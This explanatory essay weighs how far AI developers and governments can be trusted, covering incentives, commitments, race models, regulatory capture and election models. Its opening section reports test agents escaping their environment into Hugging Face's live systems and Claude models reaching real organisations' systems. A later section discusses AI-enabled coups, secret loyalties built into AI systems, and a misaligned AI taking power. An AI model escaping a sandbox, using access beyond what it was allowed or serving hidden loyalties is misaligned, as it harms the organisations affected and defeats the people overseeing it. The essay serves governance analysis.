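# Trust in AI developers and governments: how to judge their incentives and how to check them

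## What it means to trust a company or a government with AI

A few organisations decide how the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) develops and who may use it, and the public has to judge how far to trust them. Some are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google as leading developers in the United States. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among the companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord. Chinese startups make most of the best open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), a few corporations and countries control most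 of the computing power, talent and data needed for frontier work, so the decisions of a few company boards could determine how AI develops worldwide.

A government is made up of several actors. The executive (in the United States, the president and the departments) can buy AI systems, test them and restrict them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts that when the executive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company briefly suspended both for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The legislature writes the laws and can question both companies and the executive. After the November 2026 elections, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight in the coming year. Appointed officials do much of the technical work.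 The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. Courts settle disputes among these actors and with companies, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models.

By December 2026 these parties are making decisions about AI systems that act. Developers give a model tools and permissions, and the resulting agent can change a computer's configuration or launch jobs without anyone approving each step. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. No human directed the individual steps, though DeBardeleben points out that OpenAI had instructed the system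 to pursue advanced exploitation and had made it less likely to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. Models also help to build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that this had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Amodei sells the technology, which is a reason to discount the promise and perhaps the warning too, since calling AI dangerous also makes it sound impressive.

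### Trust, trustworthiness and rules

People or institutions are trustworthy if they are likely to act as they should even when that requires a sacrifice. To trust them is to believe that they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction: trust is an attitude, trustworthiness is a property, and either can exist without the other. Polls measure the attitude. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. A patient cannot learn from such figures whether a particular doctor deserves belief. Trust can be misplaced, as when supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and so can distrust, as when some parents refused a measles vaccine that was far safer than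 the disease. A poll showing wide trust or distrust of AI companies would therefore not establish whether they are trustworthy.

Trust is also usually specific. The philosopher Russell Hardin described it as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Someone might sensibly trust a developer to keep its service running but not to hold back a product that a rival is about to match. Doing X requires both competence and willingness, and philosophers disagree about what kind of willingness counts. For Hardin, it is enough that B wants the relationship to continue and therefore treats A's interests as its own. Annette Baier required goodwill. The standard objection to Hardin is that a party who only wants to keep the relationship going can neglect the other side's interests whenever the other side won't notice. This objection is a serious one for AI companies, because customers can tell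 whether a chatbot is useful but not whether its maker skipped a test for dangerous capabilities. Goodwill is also a poor public standard, however, because outsiders can see even less of it.

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a friend's morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and security technologies that make strangers predictable. Social trust is why people eat in restaurants without knowing the cook. Schneier thinks people make a category error when they treat a corporation as a friend, mistaking the organisation for its spokesperson. Many philosophers would call social trust mere reliance, and would add that the more one monitors somebody, the less one trusts them. For public purposes that hardly matters, because most people want to rely on good rules when they deal with a bank or an airline.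 A harder problem is that Schneier looks to government to supply the rules, although government's own trustworthiness is also in question. Its predictability has to come from elections, courts and a press that can find things out.

### Relying on someone who knows more

Trusting a company or a government with AI involves what economists call a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to act in your interest. (The "agent" here is a person or an organisation, not software.) A developer knows from internal tests how often its new model cheats, while the public, which bears part of the risk, sees only what the developer publishes. The term fits officials better than companies, because voters choose a government to act for them but don't choose a developer, whose managers answer first to its owners.

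Moral hazard is the temptation to act against the principal's interests because the principal cannot see the action. For example, a developer that has promised two months of safety testing may stop after two weeks if no outsider can inspect the records. Adverse selection is the problem of not knowing what kind of person or organisation one has chosen. A ministry comparing two suppliers with near-identical safety policies cannot tell which of them would hold back a dangerous model. Monitoring helps considerably with moral hazard but less with adverse selection, because it starts after the choice has been made. Markets can also make the selection worse, because buyers who cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones will not pay extra for care, so careful suppliers bear a cost that careless rivals avoid.

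Accountability means having to answer for conduct to someone who can find out about it and penalise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish it from answerability, which ends with an explanation. A developer that publishes a frank account of a security failure has answered for it, and is accountable if a regulator, a court or its customers can then penalise it. DeBardeleben stresses that accountability affects decisions early, because people know they may lose authority tomorrow if they misuse it today. An AI system has no career or standing to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the people and organisations around it.

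A credible commitment is a promise that the person or organization making it will still want to keep when the time comes, or will be unable to escape. For example, a developer's pledge to halt training if tests show danger is credible only if the developer will still think halting is worthwhile when a rival pulls ahead, or if someone else can force it to halt. Many AI pledges are voluntary commitments, which are public pledges by a company that no law enforces. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. How firmly the framework binds the developer depends on whether any law backs it.

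One way to make a promise more believable is to attach a cost to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the possibilities by how the cost falls:

- A government or company ties its hands when it commits itself before an audience that will punish a retreat, for example by promising publicly to test its models.
- It sinks costs when it pays at the start, as with large test facilities.
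- Installment costs keep falling due, as with continuing verification or accounting for the chips in a data centre.
- Reducible costs come up front but the spender can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

A costly signal is an act that a trustworthy party can accept and an untrustworthy one would avoid. Expense alone proves little, since a rich company can afford a laboratory whether or not it is trustworthy. Letting in outside evaluators who may publish what they find comes close to a costly signal, because it hurts mainly those with something to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, with limited redactions. Until the evaluators have access and are publishing, the promise only makes it harder for the companies to back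 out.

### Four questions for any party

According to O'Neill, a sensible person tries to judge someone's honesty, reliability, competence and motivation before trusting them. In public life, outsiders can rarely observe these directly and have to look for indirect signs. They can find most of these signs by asking what the company or government gains, who can remove or punish it, whether it is competent, and whether outsiders can see what it does.

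What a party stands to gain is the easiest thing to investigate and the easiest to read too much into. Anthropic's leaders say that AI might destroy humanity, and in September 2026 observers expected the company to seek $100 billion in a share sale valuing it at $2 trillion. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new regulation and also thought the proposals were good for Anthropic's business. An interest shows which way a party will lean under pressure, but it doesn't prove that the party is lying. Officials stand to gain votes, budgets and career advancement. An elected official may pander, choosing what is popular over what they know to be better, and a regulator may drift into regulatory capture, coming to serve the industry it regulates. The White House adviser David Sacks has dismissed the developers' calls for oversight as an attempt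 at regulatory capture, since a slowdown could preserve their lead. The administration has its own interest in economic growth and in staying ahead of China.

On removal and punishment, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person who can stop a system, and proof that someone has used or tested that power. Without such proof, they write, a stop authority is "a claim, not a fact". They say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Appointed officials may have the opposite problem, of being too easy to remove. CAISSI's director got the job in April 2026 and lost it within days, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials whom a superior can dismiss that quickly have a strong reason to please that superior, who may not want what the public wants.

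Competence gets less attention than motive but probably deserves as much, because companies and governments can fail without meaning any harm. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means keeping AI that is far more capable than people working toward human purposes. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

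Trust also depends on how much outsiders can see. CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings; others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and prominence. Developers also keep a great deal secret, sometimes for good reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publication alone cannot solve the problem, because many details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes external audits, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines a company's claims and practices. Disclosure that only experts can follow may also weaken public trust. O'Neill observes that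 public trust fell during two or three decades of increasingly elaborate accountability, and suspects that one cause was information that ordinary people could not use.

### Why nobody can read intentions in advance

The four questions leave out whether the party means well, which is what people most want to know. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato explained why great powers have such difficulty judging each other's intentions. Only a handful of people know a state's real plans, and they can lie if pressed. Indirect signs, such as a state's ideology or the treaties it has joined, are consistent with both peaceful and aggressive plans. Both kinds of state have motives to misrepresent themselves, and even a correct judgment of their intentions goes out of date when those intentions change.

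Most of this applies to AI. On one weekend in September 2026, the leaders of the four top American developers publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. A leader who feared the technology would say so, but so would one who wanted to keep a lead over competitors, so such a statement can be weak evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are trustworthy, and that 95% of the trustworthy ones and 90% of the rest would sign a certain pledge. Signing should then raise an observer's estimate that a developer is trustworthy from 50% to only about 51%. Now suppose that 60% of the trustworthy developers, but only 10% of the rest, would admit inspectors who are free to publish their findings. Admitting them should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

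People and owners also change. Rosato accepts that past conduct is a guide if the same leader with the same goals faces the same circumstances, but that seldom holds for long. A company gains new owners when it lists its shares. Contracts can limit what even the same leaders can do. By one estimate, Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In government, elections replace legislators, and a new president can replace the heads of departments.

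Everyday trust also depends on repetition. We expect the newsagent to have the paper today because the shop has had it every previous morning. With AI, the decisive test may come only once, for example when a developer finds that its most profitable model is dangerous, or a government finds that a system could keep it in power. Promises kept when little was at stake are weak evidence of what either would do then. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reached a similar view of the OpenAI incident, finding that stopping it offered no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

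*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) criticizes an earlier article in which Rosato made the case for his pessimism. His argument is also weaker when applied to companies rather than states. No court has authority over the great powers, but a judge can order a company to hand over its emails and a legislature can summon an official. Rosato also asks whether one state can be *confident* of another's intentions, whereas a public deciding how much power to leave in someone's hands can act on probabilities.

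### Kinds of evidence

What moves the odds depends on when the evidence arrives and who controls it.

| | The party controls it | Outsiders control it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fact | Pledges, charters, safety frameworks | Analysis of incentives, audits and inspections before a release |
| After the fact | The party's own incident reports | Documents that courts compel, official investigations, studies of how office-holders behaved |

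Only evidence available before a harm occurs can help prevent it, but much of that evidence is written by the company or government being judged. Evidence from afterwards is harder to fake, but if the decision can't be reversed, it can only warn whoever decides next. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions against letting companies assess their own work and against relying on governments alone to have the necessary expertise and agility.

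In practice, the table's categories overlap. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI companies have in many cases paid the reviewers who evaluate them and have lured away their staff with better offers. CAISI is outside OpenAI and Google, so its test reports are independent evidence about them. But it is also part of the executive branch, so anyone judging the White House has to treat what the centre publishes, or stops publishing, as coming from the party being judged.

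## What theory predicts about companies and states

Analyzing incentives can indicate how people with ordinary motives would act under pressure, and which promises they would break first, even when nobody can know their intentions.

### How companies' judgement bends

A company's managers decide how much risk to take, but other people bear much of the loss if they get it wrong. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release that has a 90% chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, which would bankrupt it. Shareholders would gain $8 billion on average ($18 billion minus $10 billion), because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Everyone together, including shareholders, would lose $32 billion on average ($18 billion minus $50 billion). The shareholders' expected gain could be enough for the release to go ahead,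 without anyone being malicious. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues more generally that private developers need not pay for the risks they impose on others, and that competitors, shareholders and limited cash push them to release quickly.

Founders and staff who hold shares personally grow richer or poorer with the company's valuation. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) note that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared reckless corporate development, and argue that market incentives then took over. They also note that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Three months of extra testing can therefore use up much of the time a model has to earn money. Schneier and Sanders favour public ownership and are inferring the companies'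 motives, but short-lived products create this pressure whether or not their remedy is right.

Belief in a mission probably makes some company leaders more careful, but it can also help them justify taking risks. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the leaders of AI companies hold their positions partly because they believe in the upside of advanced AI, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from it. A leader who also thinks their company is the most careful can justify almost any shortcut on the ground that losing to a careless rival would be worse. Leaders of several companies can reason this way at once, and at least some of them must be wrong about being the most careful.

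### A model of a safety race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of rivalry as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

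A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

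Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Since the gain is larger than the loss, the team is better off making the cut. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.5. At that point, winning is worth only half as much because half of all wins end in disaster, and the gain from a further cut would only equal the loss. In general, *s* settles at μ/(*en*), or at 1 if μ/(*en*) is greater than 1. Both teams end up worse off by their own standards, since each could expect 0.5 when both took full precautions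 and can now expect 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak and takes more care if it is strong. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its precautions depend on the size of its lead: a rival close behind forces it to cut. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

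| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make it less likely that a less capable team wins by taking big risks.

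Surprisingly, risk is lowest when developers know nothing about capability. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open, but the result applies only to knowledge of capability. An audit of whether a company had run its promised safety tests would reveal something different, and could make an agreement between rivals enforceable. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of such agreements. Developers can also try one another's products as soon as these go on sale, so the right-hand column is probably the most realistic.

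A company can have high enmity in this model without hating its rivals. If it is convinced that only it would use powerful AI well, its *e* is close to 1, and it has more reason to cut corners than a company that would be content with second place. The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that all teams feel the same enmity, that there is one winner and one moment of danger, and that each team knows exactly how safe its own system is. It also leaves out regulators and customers who could punish a team for cutting corners.

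### Promises under pressure

Suppose a firm has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready, and they turn out not to be. It would lose 10 units of value by pausing, through lost sales and a lost lead, but only 3 by breaking the promise, through damage to its reputation. So it breaks the promise. The firm may have been sincere when it made the promise, because it then expected to lose less by pausing. This is one possible reading of Anthropic's decision to drop its own pause commitment. If the firm had also deposited a bond of 8 that it would forfeit by carrying on, it would lose 11 by breaking the promise, so it would pause.

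Any bond above 7 would have been enough, provided the other numbers stayed the same. If a rival's progress raises the cost of pausing to 15, the bond has to exceed 12. If the cost stays at its original level but outsiders would detect a breach only half the time, the expected penalty with a bond of 8 falls to 5.5, and the bond would have to exceed 17. Someone other than the firm must also decide whether the safeguards are ready, because otherwise the firm can declare them ready and avoid pausing without losing its bond.

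Posting a bond also gives outsiders evidence about a firm, much as admitting inspectors does. Suppose an observer is 50% sure that a firm is careful. A pledge that all careful firms and 90% of careless ones would sign raises this only to 53%, because 100 of every 190 signatories are careful. If only 20% of careless firms would sign, the estimate rises to 100 in 120, or 83%. Three pledges of the first kind would raise it only to 58%, and even that assumes that a careless firm decides on each one independently.

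The bond works as a costly signal because a firm that expects to have its safeguards ready in time also expects its money back.

### How states' judgement bends

The teams in a race can also be countries. Suppose two governments each value mutual restraint at 3 and an all-out race at 1. Racing while the other holds back is worth 4, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. If each could detect cheating quickly enough to respond, neither could hope to get 4 by racing alone, and they would be choosing between 3 and 1.

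But governments dislike the inspections this would take. Barnett thinks major powers may refuse to open military data centres or classified research programmes. If they did refuse, even a state with no secret programme could not prove that it had none. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

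Leaders also want to stay in office, and models of elections suggest that this can lead them to make popular choices over wise ones. Voters notice a factory closing but not a disaster that a delay prevented. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay from the R Street Institute, an American group that favours free markets, reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in the Nippon Steel–U.S. Steel partnership to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. R Street worries that a government with a similar stake in an AI company would use it to influence what the company's models tell people. It objects on similar grounds to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company.

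Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. The economist Alfred Kahn explained how in 1971, in a passage that R Street quotes. Once a commission is responsible for how an industry performs, it relies on the existing companies to deliver the service, and if they fail, so does the commission. It comes to see their interests as the public's, and to see a newcomer that might bankrupt one of them as a threat. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. Kahn concluded that capture there was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to dismantle it.

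The same thing could happen with AI if a government depended on one developer's models for its defence, or owned shares that would lose value whenever its regulator delayed a release. But the airline case doesn't justify abolishing regulators everywhere. The board did harm mainly by suppressing competition, so allowing competition was a natural remedy. Where competition causes the harm, as in the safety race, removing the regulator wouldn't stop it.

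Governments also have a good reason for secrecy, because a rival that stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run its own copy. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and those officials may be the ones who decide what to classify. It weakens internal critics too. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that four physicists advised the Manhattan Project committee that considered using the atomic bomb on Japan, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Contractors on a secret AI project would have some legal protection today if they reported a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about its size.

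### Should companies lead, or the state?

Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that private laboratories should lead in the early stages of governing AI. She said that governments lack technical expertise, write laws that treat technology as static, and have authority only within their borders, while companies see developments first and already operate worldwide. She argued that self-interest, rather than kindness, can lead companies to behave well. Badly designed regulation is expensive for them, they need a functioning world in which to sell things, and their customers and employees protest, as they had recently done at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. She gave the example of companies that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for malicious purposes a couple of years before this became American policy.

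This last argument is weaker than it looks. In the race model, every team's payoff from a disaster is zero, so every team wants the world to survive, yet they still cut their precautions. The argument from regulation is better, but a company has reason to pre-empt rules only if it expects a government to be able to impose them, and Leung doubted that governments could. Screening DNA orders also seems a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a flagship product. Leung accepted that companies' incentives can diverge from the public's, that some care little and get away with it, and that outside groups would have to monitor compliance.

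Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, made the opposite case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to be a decisive military technology, and thinks a chief executive should no more command it than command nuclear weapons. He doubts any private company could protect its models from Chinese espionage without help from the intelligence agencies. Companies under commercial pressure might also race through the most dangerous period, whereas a national project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident a government would be competent, but he thinks private control would be worse.

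Aschenbrenner also predicted that such a project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by May 2026 most of the essay's technical forecasts were holding up, but the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. *Soft Nationalization* describes full consolidation as unlikely for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding, and predicts that the government will gain influence gradually through many separate policies. The choice of who should lead may therefore be less stark in practice than in theory.

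Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what merging the Western projects would change. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.) A merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also reduce it and because competitors sometimes race to look safer. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, or it might prompt China to pool its own computing power and try harder to steal the results.

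Forethought leans against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project could adopt checks and balances as policy, but its leaders could reverse them, whereas competing companies have to respond to one another to survive. Forethought calls this conclusion a best guess and says that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

Belfield compares three options: private projects, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He ranks the national project first for security but last for avoiding rivalry, preserving peace and resisting misuse. The allied partnership comes first on five of his seven criteria and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly argues that if the first project to reach AGI could end up as a world government, a coalition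 of democracies should run it under an arrangement with a fixed end date.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, and asks how to make a government project less dangerous if one happens. She proposes seven safeguards:

- Technical staff would have to report dangerous capabilities, and would have a protected channel for dissent in which a surrogate could speak for them anonymously.
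- Any worried employee could halt a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train or use a model. Before each major step, the developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe.
- Internal auditors would check that staff followed the safety rules, while a separate team did nothing but estimate the risk.
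- A geopolitics division would track other countries' progress and prepare for crises, including an attempted power grab inside the project.
- A verification programme would develop ways to check compliance with any future treaty.
- The board would set limits on how far AI systems could take over the project's own research.

One advantage of a government project is that it could set a single threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it, though it would still have foreign competitors. The larger weakness is that most of these safeguards depend on the government's willingness to obey its own board. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals, and Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become powerful enough.

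### Ruling without people's cooperation

Rulers have so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decisions, and if enough of them refuse, a seizure of power fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this need. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group inside a government or at the top of a company could take or keep power with very little human help.

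Forethought describes how a few people could gain power without openly controlling a robot army. They could keep the most capable AI systems to themselves, or build secret loyalties into widely used systems so that those systems would serve them when it mattered. Both would be easier if there were only one project, because no competitor would have systems of similar strength and fewer independent experts would be able to discover the loyalties.

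This argument creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's. He trusts democratic governments with superintelligence because their institutions have restrained them for centuries, and one of his examples is that generals refuse illegal orders. An AI system that replaced a general's troops would provide that restraint only if someone had built it to refuse such orders.

One objection concerns what AI will be like. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* contrasts an all-powerful oracle and army with "intelligence on tap", an input that is useful only in combination with many kinds of infrastructure and tools. If AI is like the second, plotters would still need the people who run power stations and weapons factories. That is reassuring for now, but less so as those places automate. Another objection is that other groups would also have AI and could resist. This objection supports having several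 developers, but it fails if one of them gets far enough ahead.

A reader who replied to *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would create a risk of losing control of AI as well as a risk of dictatorship.

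The argument suggests asking, of any company or government, how many people would have to go along with an abuse of power and whether that number is falling. It does not show that any current leader of either is planning one.

### The size of the effects

None of this reasoning shows how large the effects are in a real organisation. In the race model, two hostile teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability face a 50% chance of disaster when μ is 1 and none when μ is 2, and nobody knows what μ is for AI. The bond works because the company would lose 10 by pausing and 3 in reputation by breaking its promise, but those figures are invented, and a real company might not know its own until it had to choose. Kahn's account of capture explains how a regulator can be captured, but doesn't predict whether or how soon a new AI regulator would be. Forethought could not say whether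 a merger would concentrate power slightly or massively. To estimate such effects, researchers have to look at what officials and companies did when their incentives changed.

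## Elected and appointed officials: models and natural experiments

Officials' incentives differ most between those who have to win elections and those who don't. Economists have modelled how this difference affects decisions, and a few have measured the effect by comparing American states and cities where some elect and others appoint people to the same job. Their work helps answer the question of who inside a government should make decisions about AI.

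### Politicians and judges

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) describes a public that faces two decisions in sequence, each between two actions, one of which is better for the public. The public doesn't know which is better, but it leans towards one, the popular action, which is right with probability *p*. This probability is close to one half on technical questions and higher on familiar ones, such as questions of basic values.

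Officials know which action is better for the public. With probability *π* an official shares the public's aims, and otherwise the official prefers the worse action. Voters cannot tell the two types apart. In the model, *p* and *π* are both at least one half, so the popular action is usually right and most officials share the public's aims. The public scores 1 for each right decision and 0 for each wrong one. In the simplest version, voters learn whether the first decision was right only after choosing who makes the second.

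If the public decides for itself, it takes the popular action both times and has an expected score of 2*p*. An official whom nobody can remove follows their own preferences both times, which gives 2*π*. Maskin and Tirole call such an official a "judge", though they also mean civil servants with secure jobs.

A politician who wants above all to stay in office will pander. Their first decision is the popular one, regardless of what they know, and it is right with probability *p*. Because every politician does this, voters learn nothing about this one and re-elect them. No election follows the second decision, so the politician does as they please and is right with probability *π*. The expected number of right decisions is *p* + *π*, which is halfway between 2*p* and 2*π* and so never exceeds the larger.

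Other politicians care more about their legacy, meaning the satisfaction of having personally made the choice they believe in. They follow their own preferences from the start, and this tells voters something, because a politician who shares the public's aims will take the popular action more often than one who doesn't. Voters therefore re-elect anyone who took the popular action and replace anyone who didn't. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *π* is 0.7. The first decision is right 70% of the time, and one of four things happens next:

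- In 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6), the politician shares the public's aims and the popular action is right. They take it, stay in office and get the second decision right too.
- In 28% (0.7 × 0.4), the politician shares the public's aims but the unpopular action is right. They take it and lose their job for it, and the successor has a 70% chance of being right.
- In 18% (0.3 × 0.6), the politician has other aims and the popular action is right. They take the unpopular one and lose office, and again the successor has a 70% chance.
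- In 12% (0.3 × 0.4), the politician has other aims and the unpopular action is right. They take the popular one, which is wrong, and voters reward them with a second term in which they are wrong again.

The second decision is therefore right with probability 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.46, or about 0.74, and the total is about 1.44.

| Who decides | Expected score | With *p* = 0.6 and *π* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
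| The public | 2*p* | 1.2 |
| An official nobody can remove | 2*π* | 1.4 |
| A politician who panders | *p* + *π* | 1.3 |
| A politician who cares more about legacy | *π*[1 + *π* + 2*p*(1 − *π*)] | 1.44 |

With these numbers, the public does 0.04 better with elected politicians than with a judge if the politicians care about their legacy, and 0.1 worse if they pander.

In the model, an official panders if *β*(*G* + *R*)/*G* is greater than 1, where *G* is the value they put on making the choice they prefer, *R* is the value of simply being in office, and *β* is the weight they give to the future. With *G* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.9, the ratio is 1.35, and the official panders. If the first decision is whether to go to war, and getting their way on it is worth 2 to them rather than 1, the ratio falls to 0.9 × 1.5/2, or about 0.68, and they make the choice they prefer. This is why Maskin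 and Tirole think elected officials should take the most important decisions, though they add that the public might do better still by voting directly if it knows enough. With *π* at 0.7, direct voting does better when *p* is above about 0.75.

### Technical questions and late answers

Now suppose that officials have to study a question to find the right answer, and that making the choice they prefer is worth 1 to them. With *p* at 0.6, a judge who guesses will make that choice 60% of the time, so studying is worth up to 0.4 in effort. A politician who studies may discover that the unpopular action is right, and then has to choose between taking it and keeping their job. If a second term is worth 0.9 to a politician who shares the public's aims (before subtracting the effort of studying the next question), studying is worth only about 0.06 in effort. Some politicians would pay for an opinion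 poll, though, because it shows them which action is popular. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions are better left to judges or appointed civil servants.

The case for politicians is stronger when voters find out quickly how a decision turned out. In the example where the official's ratio was 1.35, if the chance that voters will learn the truth before the election is above 74%, even a politician with other aims makes the right first decision, because they would probably lose their job over a wrong one. The public's score rises to 1 + *π*, or 1.7, the best result so far. Between 13% and 74%, elections discipline some of the politicians with other aims, and the score is at least 1.46. Below 13%, politicians may all go back to pandering, which would return the score to 1.3.

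Elections therefore work better when mistakes are discovered sooner. Maskin and Tirole see this as a reason to have independent evaluators such as the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), and several researchers have tested the idea by studying elected mayors whose spending had been audited. Maskin and Tirole tentatively argue against electing the evaluators, because an elected evaluator might also pander and would then be little use for exposing other panderers.

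The model also has a version for decisions that divide the public. A majority wants one action and a minority wants the other. With probability *x* the majority should prevail, because the minority would lose only a little. Otherwise the harm to the minority outweighs the majority's gain. Suppose the net gain when the majority should prevail is 1 and the net loss when it shouldn't is 3. Half of all officials side with the majority, 20% side with the minority and 30% weigh both fairly, and politicians care more about legacy than office. Over two decisions, the formulas give these scores:

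| Chance that the majority should prevail | The public decides | A judge decides | A politician decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 1.60 | 1.37 | 1.50 |

Judges do best when the danger to the minority is greatest, and politicians do best when it is moderate. Maskin and Tirole suggest reading the US Constitution this way. When a case involves a constitutional guarantee, a minority may be at risk, so the case goes to federal judges with life tenure. Most other policy stays with elected politicians.

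### Which tasks suit which official

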